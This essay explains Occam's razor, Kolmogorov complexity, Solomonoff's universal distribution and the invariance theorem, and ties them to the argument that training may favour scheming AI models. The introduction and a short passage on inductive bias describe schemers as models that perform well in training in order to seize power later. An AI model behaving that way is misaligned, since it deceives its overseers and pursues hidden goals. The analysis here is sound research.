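# Is Simplicity Objective? The Universal Prior, Occam's Razor and the Simplicity Argument for AI Scheming

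## Priors, programs and universal machines: the background

When two hypotheses fit the same evidence, scientists and philosophers commonly prefer the simpler one, and many of them think it is also more likely to be true. They then need to say how they measure simplicity, and whether there is a fact about which hypothesis is simpler or the answer changes with the measure. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, separates the problem of saying what simplicity is from the problem of saying why it should affect what anyone believes. Solving one does not solve the other. For example, someone could count the symbols in every equation in a physics textbook and still have no reason to think that the short ones are true more often.

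In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at an exact measure of the complexity of a piece of data, namely the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length depends on the machine that runs the program. Simplicity realism is the view that simplicity is nevertheless objective and does not ultimately depend on a choice of language or machine. The view matters to AI because some people argue that training would favour schemers, which are models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later for their own goals. They argue this because a schemer's goals can be simpler, so they need a measure of simplicity that bears on what training actually does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, finds discussions of simplicity in this debate "often problematically vague".

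### Priors and evidence

A prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Updating means revising those probabilities after seeing the evidence. Under Bayes's rule, we multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the evidence would have if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

A bag holds nine coins, eight of them ordinary and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it three times, and it lands heads every time. The prior probability of an ordinary coin was 8/9, and an ordinary coin lands heads three times in a row with probability 1/8, so the product is 1/9. The prior probability of the trick coin was 1/9, and it always lands heads, so its product is also 1/9. Rescaling the two products so that they sum to 1 gives each hypothesis a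 probability of one half.

If the bag instead held 1,024 ordinary coins and one trick coin, the same three heads would leave odds of 128 to 1 that the coin is ordinary. The evidence and the rule are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

In this example the contents of the bag determine the prior, but a physicist comparing two possible laws of nature has nothing similar to count. Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes the establishment view among Bayesians, which is that rationality requires people to hold probabilities that are consistent with each other and to update them properly, but doesn't constrain the prior. The prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify in any absolute sense. Simplicity attracts people partly because it seems to offer a reason for choosing one prior over another.

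The unit of evidence is the bit, and one bit halves the possibilities. A yes-or-no answer can cut 1,024 equally likely possibilities to 512, and ten such answers can cut them to one. With the coins, each head halves the odds in favour of an ordinary coin, so it provides one bit of evidence. Three heads bring prior odds of 8 to 1 down to even, and ten heads do the same for odds of 1,024 to 1.

Bits also measure the length of messages, which gives a first link between probability and brevity. Charles Alexandre Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses the example of a race between eight horses. The favourite wins with probability 1/2, the next three with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the four outsiders with probability 1/64 each. Someone reporting a long series of winners in 0s and 1s does best with a one-digit codeword for the favourite and six-digit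 codewords for the outsiders. The reports then average two digits per race, compared with three if all eight codewords were the same length. In general, an outcome of probability p should get a codeword of about −log₂ p digits, or one digit for each halving of the probability.

Conversely, a scheme that assigns lengths to descriptions corresponds to a probability distribution. Sterkenburg therefore warns that if "simple" means "short to describe", it is relative to a scheme of description in exactly the way that "probable" is relative to a distribution.

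### Occam's razor

The preference for simplicity is usually called Occam's razor, after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) treats it as a family of principles and doubts that one justification covers them all. Some of these principles have nothing to do with probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes a methodological razor (it is rational to adopt the simpler theory as a working theory) from an epistemic razor (it is rational to believe the simpler theory). A scientist can follow the methodological razor just because short equations are easier to work with.

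The version at issue here concerns belief. Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), from which his remark about vagueness comes, says roughly that, given some independent notion of simplicity, simpler hypotheses are more likely before the evidence is considered. He calls this a substantive claim, and it is substantive only because the notion is independent, meaning that someone can tell which of two hypotheses is simpler without first knowing which is more probable. For example, a person who ranks hypotheses by the number of words they take to state, and then says that the wordier ones are less likely, makes a claim that could be false.

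An independent measure of simplicity is hard to find because the word covers several things. Philosophers distinguish elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of thing the theory says exist. Improving one often worsens the other. When astronomers postulated Neptune, they added an entity to their account of the solar system, but they could then explain the disturbed orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Whether that made astronomy simpler depends on whether one counts entities or principles.

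Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should have higher prior probabilities, and Jeffreys later gave a rule for calculating them. He wrote a law as a differential equation and added together its order (how many times it differentiates), its degree (the power to which it raises the highest derivative) and the absolute values of its coefficients. If the total is k, the law's prior probability is 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra unit of k adds one bit and halves the prior. A body at rest obeys dx/dt = 0, which has order 1, degree 1 and a single coefficient of 1, so k is 3 and the prior is 1/8. A body moving at constant velocity obeys d²x/dt² = 0, which has order 2, so k is 4 and the prior is 1/16.

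Karl Popper objected in 1959 that this contradicts the axioms of probability when applied to families of equations. Every straight line y = a + bx also belongs to the family y = a + bx + cx², with c equal to zero, so the true law cannot be more likely to belong to the first family than to the second. A defender of Jeffreys can reply by restricting the second family to curves where c is not zero. This removes the contradiction, but it gives no reason to think that straight lines are more common, or to give order, degree and coefficients equal weight in the sum.

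Jeffreys's recipe also shares a weakness with every measure that depends on how a hypothesis is written. A hypothesis that is long in one language may be short in another. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that one can always replace an encoding that makes a hypothesis short with one that makes it long, so there is "no encoding-invariant fact about which ...". People turned to program length in the hope that computers might offer a language general enough to avoid this problem.

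### Turing machines and universal machines

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device that was meant to do whatever a person can do with pencil and paper by following a fixed procedure. This device, now called a Turing machine, has an endless tape of cells, each of which holds a 0, a 1 or a blank. A head sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and a finite list of rules determines what it does next. For example, if the machine is in state 3 and reads a 1, a rule might make it write a 0 and switch to state 7. Other rules move the head one cell to the left or right. The machine halts when it has no rule for its current state and the symbol it is reading, but some machines never halt on some inputs.

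A Turing machine's list of rules is finite, so one can write it as a string of 0s and 1s. This makes it possible to number all Turing machines and to give one machine a description of another as input. A universal machine takes the number of any Turing machine, along with data for that machine, and reproduces step by step what that machine would do. An ordinary computer approximates a universal machine, so the same laptop can do arithmetic or play chess depending on which program it runs.

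The first part of the input is the prefix that makes the universal machine imitate the other one. The prefix has to mark its own end so that the universal machine can detect where the other machine's number stops and the data begins. In the scheme Bédard uses, the prefix consists of as many 1s as the number has digits, then a 0, then the number itself. A machine whose number has 20 binary digits therefore needs a 41-digit prefix. Any program written for the imitated machine will run unchanged after this prefix, which adds 41 digits to the input whether the program has 500 digits or a million.

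There are infinitely many universal machines. Python and Lisp can each simulate any Turing machine, and so can the typesetting language TeX, the video game Minecraft and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. They can all compute the same functions, so computing power gives no reason to prefer one over another, but they differ in how long a program must be for a given task.

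### Kolmogorov complexity

Fix one universal machine and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates the idea with a string of one million ones. A program for it needs an instruction to print a 1 repeatedly and the number of repetitions, and one million takes only 20 binary digits to write. A million tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, also produce a string of a million digits. One program for that string is an instruction to print followed by the whole string, which is slightly more than a million digits long. Almost certainly no other program is much shorter, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of a million digits. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of that length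 have a program more than ten digits shorter than the string.

A fair coin is as likely to produce a million heads as any other particular sequence of a million tosses. But a million heads has very low Kolmogorov complexity, while a typical sequence has close to the maximum. A string can also be simple in this sense without looking regular. The decimal digits of π occur about equally often, and coding the first ten billion of them one digit at a time would take about 40 billion bits, but a short program that adds up a known series produces them all.

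To apply the measure to a scientific hypothesis, one treats the hypothesis as a program that outputs the observations it predicts. For example, the laws of motion and the starting positions of the planets make a program that prints a table of where the planets will be. No procedure computes K(x) for every x, so the measure is an ideal. A search can lower the estimate of K(x) by finding shorter programs that output x, but some candidates will still be running, and no general method can tell which of them will never halt.

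Hutter holds that Kolmogorov complexity captures simplicity "in an essentially unique way", which would make it the independent measure that Occam's razor needs. He bases this on the invariance theorem, by which changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Sterkenburg and colleagues deny that any measure of this kind is independent of the encoding. Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about how much the constant matters. Its size is unknown, and for the short strings and single hypotheses that people actually compare, it could be large enough to change which one counts as simpler.

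### Neural networks and inductive bias

The same issue comes up in machine learning when we ask whether a trained network is simple. A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the colour values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog". Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and each setting of them fixes one rule for labelling every possible input. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the standard way of finding a good setting. It takes a small random batch of training examples, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the network's error on them, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats this with other batches, often for a very large number of steps.

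Low error on the training examples does not determine what the network will do on other inputs. Suppose the examples are the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The line y = 2x passes through all three, and so does the curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 4 the line gives 8 and the curve gives 14, and we can't tell from the three points which is right. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Sterkenburg stresses that every learning method must have one and that any bias will help in some circumstances and hurt in others. A Bayesian can state the bias openly as a prior, but a neural network's bias results from the network's design and the way SGD moves through the possible settings, so researchers have to discover it by theory or experiment.

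Many of these papers describe the bias they find as a preference for simplicity, which makes it easy to confuse two claims: that a simple hypothesis about a network is more likely to be true, and that SGD tends to produce networks that carry out simple algorithms. Carlsmith points out that arguments about scheming concern the second claim. They depend on the simplicity of the algorithm inside the trained model, not the simplicity of the hypothesis "SGD selects a schemer".

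## How the universal distribution is defined and what is proved about it

A Bayesian's inductive bias comes from the prior, so a prior that suited every problem would settle which bias to have. Solomonoff (1964) proposed a candidate in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. He treated induction as continuing a long string of symbols. Weather records or a physicist's measurements become such strings once someone chooses a code for them. He based a string's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. The paper contained few rigorous results, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the framework precise around 1970.

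### Feeding random bits to a universal machine

The construction uses a universal machine with three tapes. The machine reads its input tape from left to right without going back, writes on its output tape from left to right without erasing, and uses the third tape for rough work. Suppose a fair coin toss determines each cell of the input tape. The universal distribution, M, gives each string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

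A particular program of ten digits appears at the start of a random input with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. To find M(x), we add up these probabilities for the programs that print x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Counting only "minimal" programs prevents double counting. Suppose the input 0110 makes the machine print x. The inputs 01100 and 01101 also do, because the machine has already printed x by the time it reads the fifth digit. But the sum already covers every random input that starts with either of them, because those inputs also start with 0110. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) therefore counts a program only if removing its last digit leaves an input whose output does not begin with x. Without this rule, the one-digit extensions of 0110 would add another 1/16 to the sum, the two-digit extensions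 another 1/16, and so on without end.

The remaining programs are prefix-free, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another. No random input can start with two of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

The shortest program for x has length K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so M(x) is at least that large (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). Longer programs can also matter if there are enough of them. For example, 1,024 programs of 30 digits contribute as much as one program of 20 digits.

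### A toy machine

A machine with only four programs is enough to show how prediction works. Each program prints a four-digit pattern over and over.

| Program | Probability | Output | Fits the data 00? | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0000… | yes | 0 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0101… | no | 0 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0011… | yes | 1 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0001… | yes | 0 |

Suppose we have seen the digits 00. This rules out program 10 and leaves the other three, which have a total probability of 3/4. Programs 0 and 111 print 0 as the third digit, and their probabilities add to 5/8. The probability that the third digit is 0 is therefore 5/8 divided by 3/4, which is 5/6. This is Bayes's rule with programs as the hypotheses, each of which gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0.

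The toy machine is not universal, because it can't simulate other machines. It gives probability zero to any string that begins with 011, so it would never predict such a string, whatever data it received. A universal machine has at least one program for every computable sequence.

A universal machine also has programs that stop printing. Suppose we change program 111 so that it prints 00 and then runs forever, printing nothing more. M(00) is still 3/4, but now M(000) is 1/2 and M(001) is 1/8, which add up to only 5/8. The missing 1/8 is the probability that the machine prints 00 and then never prints a third digit. Mathematicians call M a semi-measure because the probabilities of a string's two continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string. Solomonoff removed the gap by rescaling, which in this example gives a probability of 4/5 that the next digit is 0 and 1/5 that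 it is 1.

Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who wants to allow for the end of the world could encode it in the data like any other event. He regards semi-measures mainly as a formal device that lets the theory cover every machine, including those that get stuck.

### The universal distribution as a weighted mixture

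We can also write M as a weighted average of hypotheses:

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Here each ν (the Greek letter nu) is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every string. A hypothesis can involve chance, as in "each digit is 1 with probability 0.7, independently of the others". The weights w act as the prior probabilities of the hypotheses. They are positive and add up to no more than 1.

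This form agrees with the sum over programs because a universal machine imitates another machine after reading that machine's prefix. When the input is random, the prefix selects a machine at random, and the bits after it serve as that machine's random input. A machine with a 41-digit prefix, as in Bédard's scheme, therefore gives its hypothesis a weight of at least 2⁻⁴¹.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that the two forms are exactly equal if each hypothesis's weight is the probability that a random input starts with a prefix for that hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a more common choice, numbering the hypotheses and giving hypothesis i the weight 2^(−K(i)). The resulting mixture equals M up to a constant factor.

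The mixture includes every semi-computable semi-measure. A semi-measure is computable if a program can calculate its probability for any string to any desired accuracy. It is semi-computable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to that probability, even if nobody can tell how far the latest estimate is from it.

The theory uses this weaker condition because no program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. Some machines get stuck on some inputs, and no general method can filter them out. But a program can list all machines, including those that get stuck, and the hypotheses these machines produce are exactly the semi-computable semi-measures. M is one of these, whereas a mixture of only the computable hypotheses is not computable and so is not one of the hypotheses it combines.

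### Dominance and the limit on extra loss

The main results depend on a property called dominance, which takes two lines to prove. For any hypothesis νᵢ in the mixture and any string x:

M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

M(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x), because no term in the sum is negative.

The weight wᵢ is the same for every string, so M assigns a string of any length at least a fixed fraction of the probability that νᵢ assigns it. Solomonoff credits this result to Levin in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*.

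Dominance limits how much worse M can predict than any hypothesis in the mixture. We measure a prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the digit that came next. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and zero for 1. Developers minimise the same kind of loss when they pretrain large language models, as *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) notes.

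The probabilities of successive digits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so their losses add up to −log₂ M(x). Someone who predicted with νᵢ would have a total loss of −log₂ νᵢ(x). Subtracting one from the other and applying dominance gives:

extra loss of M = log₂(νᵢ(x) / M(x)) ≤ −log₂ wᵢ

If the hypothesis has weight 2⁻⁴¹, the extra loss is at most 41 bits in total, even over a billion digits. This bound holds wherever the string came from.

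The original toy machine shows how a predictor accumulates this loss. Suppose the data are 0001…, the output of program 111. All four programs print 0 first, so the first digit adds no loss. The predictor then gives the correct second, third and fourth digits probabilities of 3/4, 5/6 and 1/5, which add losses of about 0.42, 0.26 and 2.32 bits. The total is 3 bits, exactly −log₂ of the program's weight of 1/8. By then program 111 is the only one consistent with the data, so there is no further loss.

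The bound is much less informative for short strings. Someone who always gives each digit a probability of 1/2 also loses 41 bits over the first 41 digits, so up to that point a limit of 41 bits does not guarantee that M does any better.

### Convergence to the true source

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that M's predictions approach the true probabilities if the data come from a computable source. The error at each digit is the difference between the probabilities that M and the source give to a 1. Over an endless sequence, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most −½ ln w, where w is the weight of the true source and ln is the natural logarithm.

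The limit is about 347 for a source with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor makes, on average, at most about 35,000 errors of that size or larger, however long the sequence is. Since the total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero with probability 1. Solomonoff proved the theorem for the rescaled version of M, and Peter Gács later extended it to M itself, with a larger limit.

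If the source is a fixed computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π, the correct digit always has a true probability of 1, so the probability that M assigns to it approaches 1. Hutter concludes that M recognises the structure of any computable sequence.

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so it does not guarantee that a long run of good predictions will be followed by another good one. Solomonoff illustrates this with a related theorem about questions and answers. He imagines asking a system about algebra until its errors are small, then asking about linguistics. Its errors would rise again, and the theorem allows for this because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, and so a higher limit on total error.

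### Why nobody can compute it

M(x) is uncomputable for the same reason as Kolmogorov complexity. Calculating it exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general method can determine this for every program, which is a form of the halting problem.

We can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's probability to the estimate when it prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but we never learn how large the remaining gap is.

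Predictions are harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such estimates. Suppose that on the toy machine, program 0 printed its first three digits long before program 110 did, and 110 long before 111. Our estimate of the probability that 0 follows 00 would start at 1, fall to 4/5 when program 110 printed its three digits, and rise to 5/6 when program 111 did. With a universal machine, the estimates converge to the right value, but they can rise and fall along the way, so a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

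No cleverer method of calculation could get around this. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof:

1. Take any computable predictor and calculate the probabilities it gives to the first digit.
2. Write down a digit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. There is always at least one.
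3. Show the predictor the digits so far, and repeat for the next digit.

This procedure is mechanical, so the sequence it produces is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on every digit and never learns the sequence.

For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 the probability (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of digits so far + 2). This probability starts at 1/2, and we can break the tie by writing 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so we write 1, the less likely digit. The probability returns to 1/2, and we write 0 again. Continuing this way produces 010101…, which has an obvious pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2.

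Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. The argument also applies to any approximation that someone could run. Solomonoff accepted this, holding that any method as accurate as his had to be incomputable, and proposed using a series of approximations with increasing computing resources. Sterkenburg replies that every such approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal predictor attractive. An approximation may still predict well on real data, but we would need some other reason to expect that.

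*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes how a machine able to solve the halting problem could compute the old predictor, but not the best predictor for the larger class of hypotheses that such a machine makes available.

### The case for the distribution and its main assumption

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff's prior accommodates both Occam's razor and Epicurus's older advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations. The universal distribution gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and tends to give more to those with short programs, though whether this justifies the razor is a separate question.

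If a Bayesian gives a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence can ever raise it, so a statistician who considers only straight lines will never conclude that the true law is a curve. The universal distribution gives every computable hypothesis a probability above zero, and the loss bound limits the loss that can result from giving the right one a low initial weight.

But this argument supports any prior that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis, whether or not the weight halves with each extra binary digit of program. The choice of universal machine also affects the weights and how hard a particular hypothesis is to learn.

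The convergence theorem assumes that the source of the data is computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities. A computable source can still be random. A fair coin is computable, for example, because a program can calculate that each sequence of n tosses has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

We can describe such a source by applying Putnam's construction to M, always choosing a digit to which M assigns a probability of at most 1/2. M then incurs a loss of at least one bit on every digit. This does not contradict the theorem, because M is uncomputable and the resulting sequence is too.

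It is hard to say whether nature contains uncomputable sources. The statistician Schervish said in 1985 that nature was not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg finds it difficult to evaluate the opposite view, that everything we could observe comes from a computable process.

The assumption can also fail for only part of the data. For example, a simple rule might determine every second digit while the digits in between come from an uncomputable source. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that M can fail to learn even a simple rule of this kind, although the rescaled version learns all such rules. This matters for tasks such as classification, where a predictor needs to learn how labels depend on inputs but need not predict the inputs.

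A defender of the distribution can instead assume that people can only use computable methods of prediction. The loss bound holds for every string, so M does almost as well as any computable predictor, whatever produced the data. On that assumption, M will succeed whenever any method available to people would. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that we can't show that induction will work, but can show that it will work if anything does. However, M is not computable, so by the defender's own assumption no one could use it.

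## Proofs about changing the universal machine

After the digits 00, the four-program toy machine gave a probability of 5/6 that the next digit would be 0. We can exchange the outputs of two of its programs, so that program 0 prints 0011… and program 110 prints 0000…. The same three programs fit the data, and their probabilities still add up to 3/4. But the programs that print 0 next are now 110 and 111, which have a total probability of 1/4. The probability of another 0 is therefore (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. A 1 is now more likely than a 0, although the data and the method of prediction haven't changed.

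We can do something similar to a universal machine. A second machine could treat any input starting with 0 as if it started with 110, and vice versa, and otherwise work like the first. It can still run every program, so it is universal too, but some programs now have four times their old probability and others have a quarter of it. To use program length as an objective measure of simplicity, we need a limit on how much such changes can matter, which the invariance theorem provides.

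### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U is universal, some prefix makes it imitate V. Call this prefix q, and let c be its length in digits. The proof has four steps:

1. Let p be the shortest program that makes V print the string x. Its length is K_V(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x on V.
2. Give U the input q followed by p. The prefix makes U imitate V, so U prints x.
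3. This input is K_V(x) + c digits long.
4. The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than this, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The same prefix works for every x, so c does not depend on x. V can also simulate U with a prefix of some length d, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d. Therefore K_U(x) and K_V(x) never differ by more than the larger of c and d. *From Philosophy to Program Size* states the inequality for any machine that U simulates and describes a universal machine whose prefixes are expressions in the programming language LISP.

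The theorem has a version for probabilities. If coin tosses determine U's input, the input starts with q with probability 2⁻ᶜ, and the digits after q then serve as random input for V. So for every string x:

M_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ M_V(x)

Changing from V to U can reduce the probability of a string by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about total log loss:

−log₂ M_U(x) ≤ −log₂ M_V(x) + c

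Someone who predicts with U therefore loses at most c bits more than someone who predicts with V, however long the data are. With a 41-digit prefix, V gives any string at most about two trillion times the probability that U does. The proof shows that c is finite, but not how large it is.

### Müller's two machines

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how large the constant can be. He starts with a universal machine that most people would consider natural, which he calls U_nice, and a string s of a million coin tosses. Almost certainly, U_nice has no program for s much shorter than s itself, so the probability that it prints s on random input is about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller then defines a second machine, U_bad:

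- If the input is 0, U_bad prints s.
- If the input starts with 1, U_bad ignores the 1 and runs the rest of the input as U_nice would.

U_bad is universal because it can compute anything U_nice can after reading one extra digit. A random input starts with 0 half the time, which makes U_bad output s, and some inputs that start with 1 also lead to s, so the probability of s on U_bad is more than 1/2. The Kolmogorov complexity of s is one bit on U_bad and about a million bits on U_nice.

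This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because the two constants are very different. U_bad needs only a one-digit prefix to imitate U_nice, but U_nice needs a prefix of about a million digits to imitate U_bad, because the prefix has to contain s. Müller thinks 2^(−1,000,000) is clearly a better answer than 1/2. He looked for a machine-independent measure that would justify this but didn't find one, and he writes that within the theory "all the universal computers are created equal".

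U_bad predicts much better than this suggests. Suppose we adapt it by giving half the prior to the hypothesis that the data will follow s and the other half to U_nice's usual mixture. If we toss a new coin, the results will probably depart from s within the first few tosses. The first departure eliminates the special hypothesis, and from then on the predictor gives the same probabilities as one based on U_nice. Its total extra loss is one bit. The two predictors keep giving very different probabilities only if the data do follow s, and in that case U_bad predicts better.

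So how much the machine matters depends on whether we choose the machines or the data first. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then collect more data, the difference in complexity per digit goes to zero. For example, if the constant is 1,000 bits, the difference is at most a thousandth of a bit per digit after a million digits. But if we fix the data first and then choose the machines, we can make the difference as large as we like by using those data as s.

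Scientists are usually in the second situation when they ask which of two explanations is simpler. They already have the data, and the theorem gives them no reason to use one machine rather than another.

### How long real interpreters are

U_bad is artificial, and a defender of program length can reply that nobody would use it. The prefix q is in effect an interpreter, a program that lets one language run programs written in another. The lengths of real interpreters therefore suggest how large the constant is for languages people do use. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents very short interpreters for two small languages. In one, binary lambda calculus, a program is a string of 0s and 1s that defines functions and applies them to one another.

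Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives most of the sizes below. The figure for C comes from the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs.

| Program | Language | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Universal machine for binary lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 232 |
| The same machine | C | 5,200 |
| Universal machine for BLC8, a version that reads whole bytes | Binary lambda calculus | 355 |
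| Interpreter for Brainfuck | BLC8 | 829 |
| List of all the prime numbers | Binary lambda calculus | 167 |

The universal machine's program is about 22 times as long in C as in the machine's own language. So we can't call a universal machine simple just because its program is short, without first choosing the language it's written in.

A BLC8 interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, gives an actual value for an invariance constant. Any string that has a Brainfuck program also has a BLC8 program that is at most about 829 bits longer. Tromp leaves the opposite interpreter, for BLC8 in Brainfuck, as an exercise, so his figures limit the difference in only one direction. All these lengths are upper limits, because someone might find a shorter program that does the same job.

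Whether 829 bits is a lot depends on the comparison. It is about 104 bytes, or roughly one English sentence. But it is also five times the length of the program that lists every prime number. If two probabilities differ by 829 bits, one is 2⁸²⁹ times the other, and 2⁸²⁹ has 250 digits.

### Finite errors and finite data

Carlsmith objects that being only finitely wrong is little comfort to anyone with a finite amount of data. He compares this reassurance to the excuse of a student who fails to hand in an essay and says that some finite amount of extra time would have been enough. He argues that the important question is whether people get enough data to make up for a bad choice of machine, and he suspects they may not.

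Tromp's figures weaken this objection when the aim is to predict a large amount of data with a low total loss. A megabyte contains eight million bits, and 829 bits is about a hundredth of one per cent of that, so switching from Brainfuck to BLC8 would add almost nothing to the average loss per digit. However, this calculation covers only languages that people have built. If any universal machine is allowed, the constant has no upper limit, and the invariance theorem gives no reason to exclude strange machines.

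A predictor with a small total loss can also make a very bad individual prediction. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that on some machines an endless string of 0s is simpler than a string that switches from 0s to 1s, while on others it is more complex. For a numerical example, take a machine V like Müller's. If its input starts with 0, V prints a thousand 0s followed by endless 1s. If its input starts with 1, V runs the rest of the input as U would. Suppose U gives a string of a thousand 0s a probability of 2⁻²⁰, and almost all of this probability comes from programs that go on printing 0s.

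After a thousand 0s, V's special program has a probability of 1/2, and everything V inherits from U has a total probability of 2⁻²¹. So V gives odds of about a million to one that the next digit is a 1, while U gives a 0 a probability of almost 1. If a 0 then appears, V loses 20 bits on that digit. But V lost 19 fewer bits than U on the first thousand digits, so its total loss is only one bit more than U's, and from then on their predictions are identical.

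The theorem therefore holds with a constant of one bit, even though V gave a false prediction a probability close to one. The one-bit limit on total extra loss would not have helped anyone whose decision depended on the thousand-and-first digit. U needs only a fairly short prefix to imitate V, because V's special program is easy to describe, so excluding machines with very long interpreters, such as U_bad, would not necessarily exclude V.

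The choice of machine matters even more when we compare two hypotheses. Changing the machine can make one hypothesis up to c bits longer and the other up to d bits shorter, so the difference between their lengths can change by up to c + d. If both constants were 829, a hypothesis could be 1,000 bits simpler than its rival on one machine and more complex on the other.

Evidence can correct for this, but only if the hypotheses make different predictions. If they do, 1,000 bits of evidence would offset a difference of 1,000 bits in length. If both hypotheses give the same probability to everything we observe, no amount of data changes their relative probability, so the effect of the choice of machine never shrinks. Carlsmith's objection is strongest in this case.

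### Whether predictions converge

Besides a limit on total loss, a defender of the universal distribution can hope that predictors based on different machines will eventually give the same probabilities. Neth calls this the convergence reply to the problem of choosing a machine. It depends on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 about two people who start with different priors and see the same data. If anything with a positive probability under one prior also has a positive probability under the other, then, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero as they see more data.

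Any two universal distributions meet this condition once they are rescaled so that their probabilities add up properly. By the invariance theorem, each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so neither gives zero probability to anything that has positive probability under the other.

Convergence with probability 1 is weaker than convergence on every sequence. If we toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1. An endless run of heads is still possible, but it belongs to a set of sequences with total probability zero. Similarly, Sterkenburg cites a proof that for any two of these universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

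All these exceptions are uncomputable, because both predictors learn every computable sequence and so come to agree on it.

Both universal distributions give the exceptions a total probability of zero, so someone who already accepts one of these priors can ignore the exceptions. A sceptic who doubts that either prior is a good guide to the world has less reason to trust that figure, since it comes from the priors themselves. But if the sceptic accepts that the data come from a computable source, Solomonoff's convergence theorem resolves the doubt, because it uses the source's own probabilities. Neither theorem gives a time by which the predictions must agree, so neither answers Carlsmith's objection about finite data.

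### Neth's dilemma

The standard objections to the universal distribution are that it depends on the choice of machine and that it can't be computed. Defenders reply to the first that predictions from different machines converge, and to the second that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

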